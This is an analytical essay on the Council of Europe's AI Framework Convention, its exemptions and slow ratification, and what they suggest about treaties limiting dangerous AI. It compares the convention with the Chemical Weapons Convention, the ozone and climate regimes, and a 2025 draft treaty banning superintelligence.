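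The AI convention is not yet late by these standards, but it is unlikely to get enough ratifications as quickly as the Budapest Convention, which has the same threshold. The Budapest Convention received its fifth ratification about 28 months after opening for signature. The AI convention reached 27 months in December 2026 and, on the October count, still needed four more ratifications. Fewer countries can also count towards its threshold, because EU members act only through the Union. They could ratify the Budapest Convention individually.

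The EU itself took almost a year to ratify the convention. The Commission proposed ratification in June 2025, and the European Parliament consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Council of Europe (2026) announced that the EU deposited its instrument at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău on 15 May 2026.

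Switzerland's government decided in February 2025 to ratify, and asked officials to prepare the necessary changes to Swiss law for public consultation by the end of 2026. Parliament would then have to approve them. Britain, Norway, Canada and Japan had signed but not ratified by late October. Hoxtell concludes from the interview with the government participant that American ratification is "highly unlikely" under President Trump. Trump has also rescinded the Biden executive order that shaped the American negotiating position.

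### Did the concession on companies pay off?

Many of the signatories probably did not need the convention to be narrowed. Norway and the EU have declared that they will apply its principles to companies anyway. Iceland and Liechtenstein, like Norway, normally adopt the EU's single-market laws. Seven other signatories, including Albania and Ukraine, are candidates for EU membership and would have to adopt the AI Act to join. An opt-out treaty would have required little of these countries beyond what they already expected to do.

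The concession mattered most for the United States and the three governments that backed it, Britain, Canada and Japan. All four signed, and American negotiators had said they could not sign without it. It is less certain that the other three would have refused to sign a treaty with an opt-out, since they may have supported the American position without making it a condition. None of the four has ratified, so the concession has so far gained their political support but no binding commitments.

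The convention may gain more members with time. The United States took almost five years to ratify the Budapest Convention, the United Kingdom and Japan about ten, and Canada nearly fourteen. Hoxtell suggests that if a few important countries ratify the AI convention, others may follow to have a say in the Conference of the Parties. Early members will write the Conference's rules of procedure and set expectations for how much governments disclose in their reports.

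The drawback of waiting, however, is that the weaker terms apply to every Party even if the United States never joins. Governments can strengthen their own declarations on private companies, but every Party would have to consent to restoring the opt-out model for all members.

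## Would a treaty on dangerous AI meet the same limits?

The convention's exemptions suggest a pessimistic argument about treaties on dangerous AI, meaning AI that could cause mass casualties or escape human control:

1. Like-minded democracies agreed on a binding treaty only after exempting national security, defence and most research, and letting each state choose how to deal with companies.
2. A treaty on dangerous AI would have to cover exactly these activities, and would need China as well.
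3. Such a treaty is therefore less feasible still.

Before the final text was public, Lamont (2024) took a similar view in *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty*. Lamont saw a split even among "relatively like minded democracies" and expected the compromises to "temper ambitions" for later agreements, particularly on human rights. Hoxtell thinks United Nations efforts, which include a wider range of political systems, are unlikely to produce meaningful AI regulation soon.

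### How much does each exemption show?

The treaty's defence exclusion shows almost nothing about whether strong AI treaties are possible. An exemption is evidence against them only if governments would have been less likely to include it in a world where strong treaties are possible. The Council of Europe's Statute puts national defence outside the organisation's scope, so its AI treaty would probably have left out military AI even if governments were willing to limit it elsewhere.

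Governments bargained over how the convention would treat national security and companies, so those results are better evidence of what a treaty on dangerous AI would face, though how much they show depends on the reasons behind them. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, had no mandate on national security, whereas France or Germany would negotiate an arms treaty in its own name. The American refusal to bind companies is stronger evidence, because a treaty on dangerous AI could not work without American companies. But the United States refused because it had no federal law binding them, and Congress could pass one.

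The numbers below are invented and only illustrate the reasoning. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a strong treaty on dangerous AI is possible.

| What the convention does | Chance of this if strong treaties are possible | Chance of this if they are not | Estimate after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excludes defence | 98% | 99% | 19.8% |
| Exempts national security | 60% | 80% | 15.8% |
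| Leaves companies to each state | 50% | 75% | 14.3% |

The three pieces of evidence are not independent, because the European position on security and the American position on companies both came from governments' reluctance to go beyond their own law. If they were independent, together they would lower the estimate to 11%, so the actual drop should be smaller.

The research exemption caused less argument. According to Hoxtell, officials feared that rules would stifle innovation and believed that risks to rights arise mainly when someone uses a system. A government that feared losing control of a model during training could not reason this way, because that risk arises before anyone uses the system.

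### Must a treaty on dangerous AI cover everything the convention left out?

A complete ban on superintelligence would have to cover armies, companies and research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on extinction risks from AI, published a full draft of such a ban in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft covers all three groups because, they argue, anyone who built superintelligence, anywhere, would threaten everyone.

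Smaller agreements would require less of states. Scher and colleagues describe a hypothetical path in which the United States and China begin with joint declarations, then exchange yearly confidential reports on their most consequential systems and warn each other of large training runs. They accept limits and inspections only later. The convention's exemptions are weak evidence against the early steps, because companies and armies would have to share information but not stop their work.

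### Why arms control differs from human rights

The treaties being compared also have different purposes. A human rights treaty mainly governs how a state treats people under its own authority. If Japanese welfare offices documented their AI systems better, Norwegians would gain almost nothing, so Norway has little reason to offer Japan anything in return. Under an arms control treaty, each state gains from the others' restraint and may therefore accept intrusive terms, even from a rival. When the United States and the Soviet Union banned intermediate-range missiles in 1987, they let each other's inspectors monitor former missile factories.

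The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, covers the areas that the AI convention leaves out or leaves to each state. Its members may never develop, produce, stockpile or use chemical weapons, and the ban binds their armed forces with no exemption for national security. Companies that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts must declare them through their governments, and international inspectors visit their plants. The treaty also limits research by allowing each country to hold at most one tonne in total of the most dangerous chemicals for research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes.

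Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can request a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The treaty's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority, so a suspected country cannot block it alone. In 1998 the United States passed a law to make its companies comply.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, and the United States finished destroying the last declared stockpile in July 2023. But Syria joined in 2013, and international investigators later found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. The United States also kept a security exception in its own 1998 law, which lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security.

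Lamont found it hard to imagine the US Senate approving any major new human rights treaty. The Senate has treated arms control treaties less predictably. It approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 in 1997 but rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests two years later.

### Why AI may be harder to control than chemical weapons

By the 1990s many armed forces saw little military use for chemical weapons, and nerve agents had almost no commercial value, but advanced AI has great military and commercial value. A government that expects to win the AI race may prefer racing to mutual restraint. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft would mean forgoing useful capabilities, giving up the American lead and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. They also concede that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

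Verification is the other difficulty. The draft relies on counting AI chips, because training the most capable models takes thousands of them. Intelligence agencies could easily find a data center with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and probably one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Their draft still requires monitoring of any cluster with more than 16 H100s (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025).

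The draft sets its threshold at 16 chips because a cluster of that size would need about two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, the most the draft allows for training a model. But better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by about two-thirds each year. After two more years at that rate, the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in under three months. The draft therefore restricts research on more efficient training. Such research is much harder to observe than a data center, and small teams with ordinary computers could do some of it.

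A treaty may also have to control how people use models that already exist. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could do much to speed up the creation of superintelligence, but they warned that monitoring such use would become harder as capabilities advanced, and might become impossible. AI has since taken on a growing share of research at the leading laboratories.

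AI would be easier to limit by treaty than chemical weapons in one respect. People can make a nerve agent in a small workshop, whereas frontier training still needs large buildings, a lot of electricity and chips from a handful of manufacturers. This makes a limit on the largest training runs more plausible than a lasting ban on progress.

### How the draft on superintelligence compares with the convention

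The Chemical Weapons Convention has been a common model for proposed treaties on dangerous AI. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drew on it and on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues borrowed the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections for their draft treaty, which differs from the Council of Europe's AI convention on nearly every point.

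| | The convention | The draft of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Prevent anyone from building superintelligence |
| Leadership | Conference of all Parties | Council that starts with the United States and China |
| Companies | Each Party chooses its measures | Each Party must stop banned training and research by anyone in its jurisdiction |
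| Security and defence | Security exempt, defence outside the treaty | Included, with less intrusive checks at sensitive sites |
| Research before release | Mostly exempt | Some research banned; approval needed for medium-sized training runs |
| Bans | Each Party considers whether it needs any | Fixed limits on computing used for training |
| Checks | National oversight bodies and periodic reports | On-site monitoring, chip registers updated every 90 days, and up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country |
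| Response to violations | Negotiation or other peaceful means | Sanctions, then sabotage or military force as a last resort |
| Amendment | Every Party must accept | Consensus of the council |
| Withdrawal | About three months' notice | 12 months' notice and surrender or disabling of large chip clusters |

The draft is far more intrusive, but its strictest check, the challenge inspection, requires consensus in the council. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own sites, where inspections matter most. Each would then have to rely on routine monitoring of declared sites, whistleblowers and its own intelligence services to check on the other.

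Other countries would have much less protection. The council could amend the treaty without their consent, and members could attack data centers even in countries that had never joined. Scher and colleagues think American and Chinese influence would bring in nearly all other states, with access to chips as an incentive and sanctions where necessary. The AI convention is not a test of that prediction, because it offers members few benefits that outsiders lack and does not penalize countries for staying out.

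### China and Article 31

China did not take part in negotiating the convention, so it would need an invitation to join, and any single Party could block that invitation under Article 31. The preamble refers to extending cooperation to "other States that share the same values".

China's absence is no evidence that it would refuse limits on dangerous AI, because nobody asked it to accept any. Without China, the convention also does not show whether rivals can agree on binding rules. A treaty that needs China from the start would have to begin outside the Council of Europe.

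### Do framework treaties become stronger later?

Some treaties that set no specific limits lead to later agreements that do. The 1985 Vienna Convention committed countries to cooperate on protecting the ozone layer but did not limit any chemical. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required deep cuts in the main chemicals responsible for ozone depletion. Its members later tightened these cuts into a near-complete phase-out, and every UN member state has joined.

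The climate convention of 1992 also began with general commitments. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added binding targets, but only for industrialized countries. The United States signed it but never ratified it, Canada withdrew, and global emissions kept rising. The Paris Agreement of 2015 instead lets each country set its own target, much as the AI convention lets each Party choose how to address companies.

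The ozone and climate frameworks were similar in form, so the difference lay mainly in the problems they addressed. A few companies made most ozone-depleting chemicals, and they could develop substitutes. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries outside it, which gave those countries a reason to join. Whole economies depended on fossil fuels, which were much more expensive to replace.

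AI shares features with both ozone-depleting chemicals and fossil fuels. A few firms make the advanced AI chips, and Scher and colleagues would let only treaty members buy them, a rule that resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. But governments have no harmless substitute for more capable AI, and its uses are spreading through the economy as those of fossil fuels did. A treaty on dangerous AI would have better prospects if it limited only the most advanced training and left existing models in use, as Scher and colleagues' draft tries to do.

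The convention's own rules make it difficult to strengthen. Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers through a qualified majority vote that binds them all, whereas any Party to the AI convention can block an amendment. Willing governments could write a separate protocol, but it would bind only those that joined.

### Should national laws or a treaty come first?

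The convention's history offers some support for passing national laws first. The EU could ratify because its AI Act already met most of the convention's requirements, while American negotiators had no comparable law and would make no commitments about companies. Hoxtell suggests that other regions might copy the EU's combination of treaty principles, detailed legislation and a method for assessing risks. Lamont saw a near-term need to make different national approaches work together.

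The same history also shows a disadvantage, because EU governments first settled on excluding national security from the AI Act and then carried the exclusion into the treaty. Hoxtell also writes that if governments wait until the effects of a new technology are clear, established practices may be hard to change.

The case for agreeing a treaty before passing national laws is strongest where a country that restrains itself alone would lose ground to competitors. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Congress would have little reason to impose such a pause without a Chinese commitment. Treaties have also led to national laws before. The United States amended its Clean Air Act to ban ozone-depleting substances after joining the Montreal Protocol, and it passed a law on chemical weapons after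 ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Governments could take some steps before a treaty and leave the most expensive limits until they reach an agreement. Scher and colleagues list steps that a country could take alone, such as tracking chips and requiring AI companies to share information with officials. These would give negotiators better information and inspectors something to check.

Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill.

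### Where governments stood in late 2026

By late 2026, governments were discussing human control of AI at the highest level, but none of the initiatives below had produced binding rules. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed it in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not describe any. The Chinese account called for keeping AI "always under human control".

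US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. Axios reported that after a September summit, Washington had also announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. These resemble the early steps in Scher and colleagues' staged path, and they concern the military uses that the convention excludes.

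Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office said Britain would pursue it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States, China, India and Russia. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. It would bring in countries that the Council of Europe left out, but it was still only a proposal.

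The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons came closest to negotiating a treaty. On 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text and that governments have not decided whether to make it binding. The United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.
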